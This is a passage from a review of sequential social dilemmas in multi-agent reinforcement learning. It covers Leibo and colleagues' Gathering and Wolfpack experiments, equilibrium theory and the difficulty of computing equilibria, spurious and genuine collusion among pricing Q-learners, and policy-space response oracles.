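3. Play the policies against each other for an episode in the version of the game under study, and enter the rewards in the matching cells of the table.
4. Repeat with fresh draws until the averages settle, then check the inequalities.

Many settings of both games were tested. Most of the Gathering settings that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed encourages aggression in these settings because an agent that tags and removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear does too, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts, depending on the setting.

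### Changing the agents

Leibo and colleagues next changed the agents and left the rules alone:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| higher discount factor | more defection | more defection |
| larger store of past experience | less defection | less defection |
| larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

It may be surprising that agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, cooperated less. Leibo and colleagues explain this in Gathering by describing aggression as a kind of investment. An agent spends time lining up its shots and benefits later, while its rival is away. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to attack and gains an extra tenth of an apple on each of the next 25 steps. With γ = 0.99, the extra apples are worth about 2.2 apples now, so attacking is worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, they are worth about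 0.84, so it is not. Leibo and colleagues give no corresponding explanation for Wolfpack.

Other learners behave more as the theory of repeated games suggests. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018), idealised Q-learners in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma reached a high-reward outcome only above a critical discount factor, and only from some starting points. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested language models with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a donation game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. Most cooperated more as the discount factor rose. The later section on equations that describe learning agents addresses why the result of Leibo and colleagues differs from theory.

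An agent learns from random samples of its recent steps, which are kept in a store that Leibo and colleagues call a batch. The standard store held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million steps. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent makes it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering, and that dodging benefits more from practice than aiming does. In Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate. But a larger store also contains older experience, from a time when the other agent behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warn that such obsolete experience can confuse agents that learn side by side. Enlarging the store therefore changes both the amount of experience and its age, and it is hard to know which matters.

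Leibo and colleagues treat network size, the number of units in the hidden layers, as a rough stand-in for cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity compared, and they hunted alone less often in Wolfpack.

The proposed explanation is that defection is harder to learn in Gathering and cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack. An agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other agent, but to tag the other agent, it has to track a moving target, face it and hit it twice. A wolf can chase prey without paying attention to its partner, but to share the capture, it has to account for its partner's position. In each game, a larger network helps with the policy that requires more coordination with the other player.

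In their blog post, Leibo and colleagues suggested that trained agents approximate the rational agent of economics. This seems wrong given their own result, because a perfectly rational agent would not refrain from attacking just because aiming is hard to learn. The paper has a more modest interpretation, in which the model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation.

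### The case against the matrix

The main argument of the paper can be put like this:

1. Gathering and Wolfpack both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. Someone who modelled them only as matrix games would therefore use the same model for both and reach much the same conclusions about both.
3. Yet larger networks make agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.
4. So the matrix omits something that affects whether agents cooperate.

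On this account, the missing ingredient is how hard it is to learn to carry out each policy.

The first premise is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of game, so it is equivalent to Gathering only in some settings. Leibo and colleagues compare networks across a range of team rewards, not only those that make Wolfpack a Prisoner's Dilemma. Where Wolfpack is a Stag Hunt, the two matrices differ, so we would not expect the same behaviour in both games. Even two Prisoner's Dilemmas can differ in how much greed and fear they contain, and this will affect a learner that responds to average rewards.

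The argument still holds, because a payoff matrix doesn't show how hard a policy is to learn, and the experiments give good reason to think that this difficulty matters. But the evidence doesn't establish that two identical dilemmas led to opposite behaviour.

### Who decides what counts as defection?

The analyst chooses both the thresholds and the measure. The definition treats α as a property of the policy alone, but the same policy can score differently with different partners. If α counts shots, for example, an agent that fires only in self-defence looks aggressive whenever it meets an aggressive partner. In practice, Leibo and colleagues sorted their policies by the conditions in which the agents had trained, so the thresholds had little direct effect on the results.

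Wang and colleagues drop the thresholds and require only that one policy be more cooperative than the other. They produce such policies by training agent i on the reward rᵢ + a·rⱼ, where rⱼ is the other agent's reward and a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the agent maximizes only its own reward, and at a = 1 it maximizes the total. The intermediate policies come from averaging the action probabilities of a cooperative and a defecting policy, with a weight w on the cooperative one. The weights only rank the policies, so one with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative. Averaging could also make an agent less skilled, since one that switches at random between aiming and picking apples may do neither well.

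Another approach is to have an algorithm separate cooperative from selfish behaviour. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) does this in the Coin Game, in which red and blue agents pick up red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The researchers let untrained agents play and saved the last few moments before each reward. They trained a network to predict the rewards and the coin's colour from these clips, then grouped the clips by how the network represented them. One group contained cooperative behaviour and the other selfish behaviour.

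No one had to set a threshold on aggression, but human judgement still entered the process at an earlier stage. The researchers told the algorithm to find exactly two groups, and they trained the network to predict coin colour, which separates cooperation from defection in this game. This seems unavoidable, because "cooperation" is a description that people apply to behaviour, and it cannot be derived from the rewards alone.

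### Cooperators from a different world

A more serious problem is that the cooperators and defectors in Gathering had trained in different environments. A cooperator trained where resources were plentiful has had little practice at dodging. If it does badly against an aggressive agent when resources are scarce, the reason may be its inexperience rather than its peacefulness. The estimate of S would then be too low, and the matrix would show more fear than it would with a well-prepared peaceful agent.

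*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner test of how the environment affects cooperation, because it keeps the rewards fixed. Two agents share a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. The agents get 25 each for reaching the stag together, while an agent gets 2 for reaching a plant and loses 1 for reaching the stag alone. The game has eight versions, which differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random places, whether the stag does, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or wanders at random. Independent learners learned to hunt together much of the time in five versions. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they almost always foraged.

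The researchers then trained new agents for those three versions in two stages. The plants were worth nothing during the first half of training, so the agents had to learn to hunt, and regained their value in the second half. Many of the agents' hunts survived the change. This produced cooperative and defecting policies that had both finished training in the same environment. Averaged over 5,000 episodes, the payoffs to one of the players were:

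| Starting places (the stag wanders in all three) | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agents and stag fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| agents and stag random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 |

All three are Stag Hunts, since R is the highest payoff and P is greater than S. The values of R also show that the label "cooperative" is loose. A pair that always caught the stag would earn 25 each, so an average of 8.38 means the "cooperators" may have hunted successfully in little more than a quarter of their episodes.

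Yasir and colleagues conclude that the agents had settled into the bad equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. The table shows that neither player would gain by swapping its foraging policy for the hunting one, but it leaves out every other policy a player could adopt. Policy-space response oracles, covered in the next section, are meant to narrow this gap by adding new policies to the table.

They attribute the foraging to the complexity of the environment, meaning how many of its features are random, but this doesn't quite fit their results. Random movement by the stag was enough to produce foraging when everything started in a fixed place, but agents still hunted in a version where the stag both started and moved at random. The researchers also trained a single network to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it did poorly in the same three versions. Since a single controller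 has no partner to fear and faces no social dilemma, much of the failure to cooperate must come from the difficulty of learning to catch a moving stag.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, including Leibo, 2025) reports an even clearer case. The researchers examined three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning, and produced policies for each game by varying the training or how rewards were shared. They then used Schelling diagrams, which a later section explains, to plot what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators varied. Two of the games qualified as social dilemmas, but the third, Externality Mushrooms, did not.

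In that game, five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red one gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2, shared among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent earns more for itself by eating green mushrooms, because more of them then grow and it gets a share when the others eat them. Agents that trained with all five players from the start still ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. This looks selfish, but they had not learned the benefit of eating green ones, because it arrives many steps later and through other agents' actions. Agents learned to eat green mushrooms only when the researchers began with one player and added the rest gradually.

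These results support Leibo and colleagues' central idea that the difficulty of a policy affects whether agents cooperate. But if difficulty alone can produce selfish-looking behaviour, such behaviour is poor evidence that a game is a social dilemma. Neither study varied network size, so neither replicates the 2017 result.

### Could a matrix with learning costs do the same?

Subtracting a penalty for learning from the payoffs in a matrix game reproduces the Gathering result, although Leibo and colleagues say that no adjustment of the payoffs could account for differences in how hard policies are to learn. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section has R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Let c be the penalty for learning to defect, as in Gathering. If c is 1.5, defecting earns 2.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. If a larger network brings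 c down to 0.5, defecting earns 3.5 and 0.5, and is better in both cases.

In Wolfpack, by contrast, the penalty applies to cooperating. Reducing this penalty cannot make cooperating the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns more even when there is no penalty. In a Stag Hunt, it can if the other player also cooperates. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the payoff for mutual cooperation to 2.5, so a player does better by defecting for 3. Reducing the penalty to 0.5 raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3.5, which makes it an equilibrium again.

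A payoff matrix that accounts for how hard each policy is to learn can explain why larger networks cooperate more in Wolfpack when the game is a Stag Hunt, but not when it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least if players simply choose the row with the higher payoff. An experiment that compared network sizes only in the Prisoner's Dilemma settings would make the argument much stronger.

Economists have included costs of this general kind in repeated games since the 1980s. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) models a strategy as a small machine with internal states, each of which costs the player k. Always defecting needs one state and tit-for-tat needs two. When two tit-for-tat players meet, neither ever uses its "defect" state, so a player can save k by dropping it and cooperating unconditionally. Defectors can then exploit that player. Always defecting is the only evolutionarily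 stable strategy in this model, meaning that a small number of newcomers with another strategy cannot displace it. In simulations with low costs, however, the population still moves through a range of levels of cooperation.

Counting states makes useful cooperation more complicated than defection, as in Wolfpack, but it doesn't reproduce Gathering, where defection is harder. Always cooperating and always defecting each need one state, so the count gives no reason for defection to be harder. A modeller could add that difficulty by hand, but would need a basis for deciding how large to make it. In a gridworld, the difficulty of aiming follows from the map, the beam and the learning algorithm, so nobody has to specify it. This advantage is modest, because the difficulty is only as realistic as those three things are.

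### How the definition has changed

The term "sequential social dilemma" caught on, and later papers broadened its meaning. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) restates the two-player definition and adds one for any number of players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the inequalities to players with unequal payoffs, so each player's own payoff must be higher under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.

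Willis and colleagues replace the inequalities with three conditions. The total reward must rise whenever one more agent cooperates, each agent must sometimes do better by defecting, and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first condition makes this definition stricter in one respect, since even a lone cooperator has to raise the total. The gridworld Stag Hunts of Yasir and colleagues would fail it, because a lone hunter reduces the combined payoff from about 4 to a little over 2.

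Other papers use the term "sequential social dilemma" without classifying policies as cooperative or defecting. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a dilemma in which selfish actions bring immediate benefits while the harm to the group develops over a longer period. That fits overharvesting well but is close to the opposite of Gathering, where the selfish act takes time now and brings its benefit later. The finding that patient agents defect more should therefore not be assumed to apply to every game called a sequential social dilemma.

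Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses it to test policies that language models write, with apples and tagged agents both returning after 25 steps. A language model can write an instruction to turn towards the rival and fire without practising it, so the aggression that small networks struggled to learn in 2017 may come easily to these agents.

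## Equilibrium predictions and where learning agents end up

In an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A learning process has resting points, where the agents' policies stop changing. A resting point need not be an equilibrium, because an agent can stop changing its policy while a better one is available. For example, a fisher may never again try letting the stock recover, even though it would gain by doing so. Learning can also carry agents away from an equilibrium that they start right next to.

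### Too many equilibria

Equilibrium theory has its own problem because it permits too many outcomes. By the folk theorem for repeated games, any average payoffs the players could jointly produce can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it can guarantee itself against hostile opponents.

When players are patient, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many equilibria, including steady cooperation, endless defection and many lopsided arrangements. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates in two rounds out of five, Ann averages 1.2 per round and Bob averages 3.6. This pattern is an equilibrium if both are patient and each threatens to defect forever after any departure from it. Ann is being exploited, but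 she still gets more than the 1 per round she could guarantee herself by always defecting.

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a version of the folk theorem for Markov games. It requires that neither the long-run payoffs available to patient players nor the payoffs they can guarantee themselves depend on the starting state, along with a technical condition on the range of payoffs. A fishery may meet the first requirement if its stock can always recover, but not if the fish can die out, because no strategy earns anything once they are gone.

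Giving the players short memories doesn't shrink the set of equilibria much. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite folk theorems for players who remember only a limited number of past rounds.

### Equilibria that are hard to find

One way to narrow the set of equilibria is to consider only stationary strategies, which depend on the current state and ignore both the history and the date. This rules out most threats. But Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding even one such equilibrium can be very hard. Their result concerns PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary payoff table is among the hardest problems in the class.

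Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game is at least as hard as anything in PPAD, even under conditions that ought to make it easy:

- There are only two players, and only one of them acts in each state.
- The discount factor is one half, so the distant future hardly matters.
- An approximate answer will do, in which no player can gain more than some fixed small amount by deviating, whatever the state.

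If the last condition only has to hold on average over starting states, the proof needs either a tolerance that shrinks as the number of states grows or an extra conjecture.

Weakening the equilibrium concept doesn't make stationary equilibria of Markov games easier to compute. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to every player, and nobody would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. A computer can find one quickly for a one-shot payoff table. But in Markov games where players take turns, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so it is just as hard to find.

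The difficulty disappears if strategies may depend on the time step as well as the state, because a computer can then work backwards from a distant final step. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that lets players who don't know the game learn such an equilibrium, provided they all follow the algorithm and share a source of random numbers. The experience required grows only polynomially, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰, which is ten billion at γ = 0.9.

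These are worst-case results. The proof builds games whose states simulate the gates of a circuit, and a real fishery may be far easier to solve. Still, the result weakens equilibrium as a prediction, since people are unlikely to reach an outcome that no known method can find in reasonable time. The limit applies equally to learning agents, because a learning rule that quickly reached a stationary equilibrium in every Markov game would be an efficient method for finding one.

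Running the learning agents produces one of the many outcomes that game theory allows. Whether to trust that outcome depends on whether the agents' behavior settles at all, and on what makes it settle there.

### Learning that never settles

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by shifting towards the moves that have scored best. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time. In the zero-sum version, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players' frequencies circle around this equilibrium without approaching it. If ties also carry a payoff, their play can become chaotic, so that a tiny difference in starting frequencies leads to very different play later.

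To find out how common this is, Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with many moves per player and applied a learning rule that psychologists and economists have fitted to human play. Players with short memories converged to a single point. Among players with long memories, play was often chaotic when one player's gains tended to be the other's losses. When their interests were aligned, there were many stable points, and which one they reached depended on the starting conditions. Social dilemmas mix conflict with common interest, so either problem could arise in them, although random payoff tables lack the structure of a real dilemma.

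In both studies, agents choose from a fixed list of moves. For continuous states and actions, *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest negative result. In these games, the next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions, and costs are quadratic. They are among the simplest continuous games, and standard equations give their equilibria. The paper proves that policy gradients can come to rest only at Nash equilibria in this setting. But it also gives conditions under which learners move away from the equilibrium even if they start very close to it, and games that met these conditions were easy to generate. In simulations, the players ended up in cycles, and even their average behaviour over a cycle was not an equilibrium.

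Learning agents can keep cooperating even when their strategies never settle. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a population that learns which of 100 strategies to use in a repeated donation game. Each strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for when the other player has just cooperated and one for when it has just defected. The population first moved to constant defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version of it. After that it cycled endlessly among three strategies, but nearly everyone cooperated throughout the cycle, and average payoffs stayed close to those of full cooperation. The cycling therefore matters little for predicting how much people cooperate, though it is a problem for predicting which strategy they use.

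### Algorithms that set prices

Economists have examined the gap between equilibrium and learning most closely in markets, where firms increasingly let software set their prices. Competing sellers face a social dilemma among themselves, although their customers benefit when the sellers defect. Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. If those were the only two prices available, the firms would face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the demand formula, each firm would earn a profit of about 0.34 if both charged the high price and 0.22 if both charged the low one, while a firm that undercut alone would earn 0.37 and leave its rival with 0.12.

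In the simulations, each firm chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each used an independent Q-learner that observed both firms' last prices, so each learner had 225 states and a table of 3,375 values. The firms began by pricing at random, and their exploration rate then fell steadily towards zero. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and exploration schedule, ending a session once neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range values of both settings, this took 850,000 periods on average.

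Profit gain is measured on a scale from 0 per cent at the competitive profit to 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. It averaged between 70 and 90 per cent across the whole range of settings. In the setting studied most closely, it was 85 per cent, and the firms settled on constant prices in about two thirds of the sessions. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods. The profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

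To an economist, firms collude when each keeps its price high because the rival's response would make a cut unprofitable. High prices alone do not show that firms have learned to do this. Calvano and colleagues tested for it by forcing one trained firm to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both firms then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. In about half the sessions, the prices each firm charged when neither deviated were a best response to the other's strategy.

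Two further results fit this reading. Firms that gave little weight to the future made a much smaller gain (16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35), and so did firms with no memory of past prices. Threats cannot work in either case, since the first group does not care about future punishment and the second cannot carry it out.

### Cooperation by mistake

Some learners cooperate even though defecting would earn them more. Economists who study pricing call this spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, which depends on punishment. Geng and colleagues derive a clear case in a one-shot donation game, where a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player receives b. With b = 3 and c = 1, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

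Two Q-learners without memory play this game over and over. They start with identical value estimates, which are higher than the game can justify. Because the estimates stay equal on average, both agents change their preferred action at the same moment, and the following happens:

1. While both prefer to defect, they try defection often and find that it earns little against another defector. Its estimate drops fast. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate stays high and soon comes out on top.
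2. While both prefer to cooperate, cooperation earns nearly 2. Now and then one of them explores by defecting against a cooperator and earns 3, so the estimate for defection creeps up.
3. When defection overtakes cooperation, both switch to defecting, and its estimate collapses again.

The agents therefore stay near the point where the two estimates are equal, and they cooperate nearly all the time. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the formula in the paper implies that both prefer cooperation 97 per cent of the time. An agent's partner then cooperates in 94.9 per cent of the rounds in which the agent cooperates, but in only 61.5 per cent of those in which it defects. Cooperation thus seems to earn 3 × 0.949 − 1 and defection 3 × 0.615, both about 1.85. Each average is accurate, but the partner behaved differently in the two sets of rounds, and if its behaviour had been the same in both, defection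 would have earned 1 more.

For the two estimates to be equal, the partner's cooperation rate must be higher by c/b when the agent cooperates than when it defects. Here that is a difference of one third. Exploration weakens the link between the two agents' actions, and the difference can never exceed (1 − ε)². The false resting point therefore exists only when (1 − ε)² is greater than c/b, or in the form that Geng and colleagues give:

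ε < 1 − √(c/b)

For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is about 0.42. Above it, the agents end up defecting. The derivation assumes that the agents learn slowly, update after every round, and start out identical and sufficiently optimistic.

The same fault appears in research on pricing. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three factors behind it from earlier research on learners without memory: little exploration, updates only to the action just taken, and frequent rounds in which the firms act alike. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes earlier work by Banchio and Mantegazza, who call the effect "spontaneous coupling". It also proves that Q-learning firms can spuriously lock in high prices even when they remember the previous period's prices. This memory makes punishment possible, but punishment isn't necessarily the reason prices stay high.

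### Cooperation that holds up

In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that Q-learning agents that remember the last pair of moves can also reach a real cooperative equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, is to cooperate if both players made the same move last time and defect otherwise. After one player defects, both defect once and then return to cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player who cheats against Pavlov gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating lowers the player's total discounted payoff if the discount factor γ is above one half.

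In the proof, the agents start by always defecting and then change strategy twice. Defecting after mutual defection earns little, so its estimated value falls below the untested estimate for cooperating, and the agents start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation until it falls below that of cooperating, and from then on they always cooperate. With little exploration and a small learning rate, the agents reach a cooperative policy with high probability.

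As in the false resting point, optimism leads the agents to cooperate, because they try cooperating only when defection has yielded less than they expected. Here, however, neither player can gain by leaving Pavlov once both have adopted it. Geng and colleagues also find Pavlov stable in the repeated donation game, under conditions covered in the later section on equations.

The theorem holds only for certain initial estimates, so it is narrower than its title may suggest. With the same payoffs and γ = 0.6, the initial estimate must lie between 2.5 and about 4.4 for cooperating after mutual defection, and between about 4.4 and 7.5 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. If agents begin by defecting and their estimates for cooperation are zero, they never stop defecting. The initial estimates, which the programmer sets, therefore determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and it is hard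 to say what these estimates correspond to in a firm or a fishing village.

The two players also share a single table of values. In the version without exploration, they therefore always make the same move and never learn what happens after one defects and the other cooperates. Their rule of defecting in that situation, the part of Pavlov that deters cheating, is left over from the initial policy. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on the shared table, and they cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners keep switching strategies but play Pavlov most of the time.

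Raising the exploration rate does not separate genuine cooperation from the spurious kind, because too much exploration destroys both. Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation when agents took the action they rated worse a fifth of the time, since Pavlov is then no longer stable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes the same point about firms. A firm gains nothing from keeping its price high against a rival that prices at random, because the rival will not punish a price cut. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learners with enough exploration do not collude, but this could be because exploration prevents genuine collusion or because it prevents the spurious kind. A better test is to freeze the trained strategies and calculate whether an agent would gain by cheating.

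### Do the pricing algorithms really punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran that test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. They first confirmed the original finding. Prices were high, the rival nearly always responded to a forced price cut by cutting its own price, and a one-period cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs.

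They then used dynamic programming to calculate the exact best strategy against each frozen partner, which is feasible with 225 states. On average, the best strategy earned 17.5 per cent more than the one the agent had learned, and in only one pair were both agents already playing a best response. The rival's reaction makes it unprofitable to undercut once and then return to normal, but it does not deter a firm that plans its next prices around that reaction. On this account, prices stay high because neither firm tries the deviations that would be profitable.

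This contradicts the claim of Calvano and colleagues that even a very clever opponent could gain little from their trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier test considered only a single price change, after which the firm returns to its learned strategy. Training may also explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best strategy fell to 10.4 per cent. The gain didn't disappear, but five pairs are too few to settle its size.

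The weakest of their other tests concerns how prices recover. In 89 per cent of pairs, prices returned to the same path from every possible starting point, and a forced price increase set off the same price war as a cut. They conclude that the return to high prices is mechanical and shows no sign of a rule against cheating. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same recovery in 92 per cent of sessions and interpreted it as firms restarting their cooperation. Neither interpretation follows from the recovery alone. Two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every state and react to any mismatch, yet Pavlov does deter cheating.

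In a more telling test, the researchers paired each agent with a rival that really did punish undercutting, a grim-trigger strategy that started at a high price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation.

The trained strategies also kept prices high only with the partners they had trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, while pairs drawn from different training runs averaged 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier made a similar swap but let the agents keep learning. Profit gains fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered as the new partners learned.

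The high prices in these simulations are therefore real, but the explanation for them is at best incomplete. The prices also depend on the set-up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same range into 200 prices and kept the amount of training fixed, the average fell to 0.23. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) observes that the simulated firms explore at no cost, because the studies measure profits only after learning has finished. A real firm would bear the cost of hundreds of thousands of pricing experiments.

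Results for deep learners are mixed. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small deep Q-network in the Prisoner's Dilemma, first against a random opponent and then against itself, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. In markets, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that tabular Q-learners colluded more than deep learners. Collusion also varied between deep algorithms, and proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, was among the least prone to it. A finding about Q-tables may therefore not hold for neural networks, and a finding about one network may not hold for another.

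Some evidence comes from real markets. After 2017, German petrol stations increasingly adopted software that learns to set prices. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Bertrand and colleagues, found that margins rose only where competing stations had both adopted it. Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, which would fit a process of learning. But firms seldom disclose their algorithms, and the 2025 survey finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. The petrol station evidence shows that pricing software can raise prices, and the simulations offer one possible reason.

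### Policy-space response oracles

The best-response test that exposed the pricing algorithms needs a complete list of states. A gridworld seen through images has far too many, so the analyst has to train a best response instead of calculating it. Policy-space response oracles, a method from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a way of searching for equilibria:

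1. Give each player a small set of policies. The simplest choice is a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play every combination of policies against each other and record the average returns in an empirical payoff matrix.
3. Use game theory to solve the matrix. The solution gives each player a probability for each of its policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy with deep reinforcement learning. In every training episode, draw the opponents from their current policies with the probabilities from step 3.
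5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing cells of the matrix, and go back to step 3.

Step 4 freezes the opponents, which removes the non-stationarity that undermines independent learners. The loop can stop when no new policy earns more than the current mixture. If step 3 found an exact equilibrium of the matrix and step 4 found true best responses, that mixture is also an equilibrium of the full game. An equilibrium of the two-policy tables used by Yasir and colleagues was not guaranteed to be an equilibrium of the full game.

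Several older methods differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the opponent's latest fixed policy gives iterated best response, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the other's last strategy. Weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play, a classic learning model in which players respond to the average of past behaviour. Using equilibrium weights in a two-player game gives the double oracle algorithm. Independent learning is the extreme case in which the opponent is also still learning.

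Lanctot and colleagues wanted to fix policies that work only with the partners they trained with, a weakness the pricing agents also showed when they changed partners. They found that this weakness was worse when agents could see less of their environment. Their method trains policies against a mixture of old policies, so that each one learns to cope with several kinds of opponent. They keep a minimum probability on every old policy because a best response to one exact equilibrium may do badly against opponents who play differently.

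The method requires a lot of computation. With K policies for each of n players, the matrix has Kⁿ cells, so ten policies and five players give 100,000 cells, each estimated from many episodes. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation. It trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and never stores the full matrix, but it only approximates the original procedure. Solving the matrix raises the hardness problem again, because finding a Nash equilibrium of a large table is PPAD-hard when the players' interests are not directly opposed. The experiments by Lanctot and colleagues use simpler rules for choosing the weights.

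The method also doesn't solve the problem of too many equilibria. If it starts in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a policy that moves at random, the best response is to always defect, because a random player ignores what the other does. A player that always defects ignores the other's moves too, so the best response to any mixture of these two policies is still to always defect. The method then stops at mutual defection, which is a genuine equilibrium, and never produces tit-for-tat.

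If tit-for-tat is in the initial set alongside constant defection, and γ is 0.9, the matrix becomes a Stag Hunt:

| Policy | Return against tit-for-tat | Return against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| constant defection | 13 | 10 |

Mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are now both equilibria. The rule used in step 3 selects one of them, and neither player can then gain by switching to a new policy. The starting policies and the solver thus determine which equilibrium the agents reach, as optimistic initial values do in Q-learning.

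Step 4 has a further weakness, because reinforcement learning may miss a better response. Rawat warns that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of it. Finding a profitable deviation through training proves that the agents were not in equilibrium, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they were, because the deviation may have been too hard to learn, as catching a wandering stag was for the gridworld hunters.

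## Reciprocity when defection must be recognised from behaviour

Policy-space response oracles find cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only if someone includes tit-for-tat in the starting policies. Tit-for-tat takes one line of code in a matrix game, because the agent only has to copy the other player's last move. In Gathering or Clean Up, copying a partner's last step would achieve nothing, and it may take hundreds of steps to tell that the partner is defecting.

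To play tit-for-tat in such a game, an agent needs:

- a cooperative policy, to follow while all goes well
- a selfish policy, to retaliate with
- a measure of how much the partner has gained by deviating from cooperation
- a rule for how long to retaliate.

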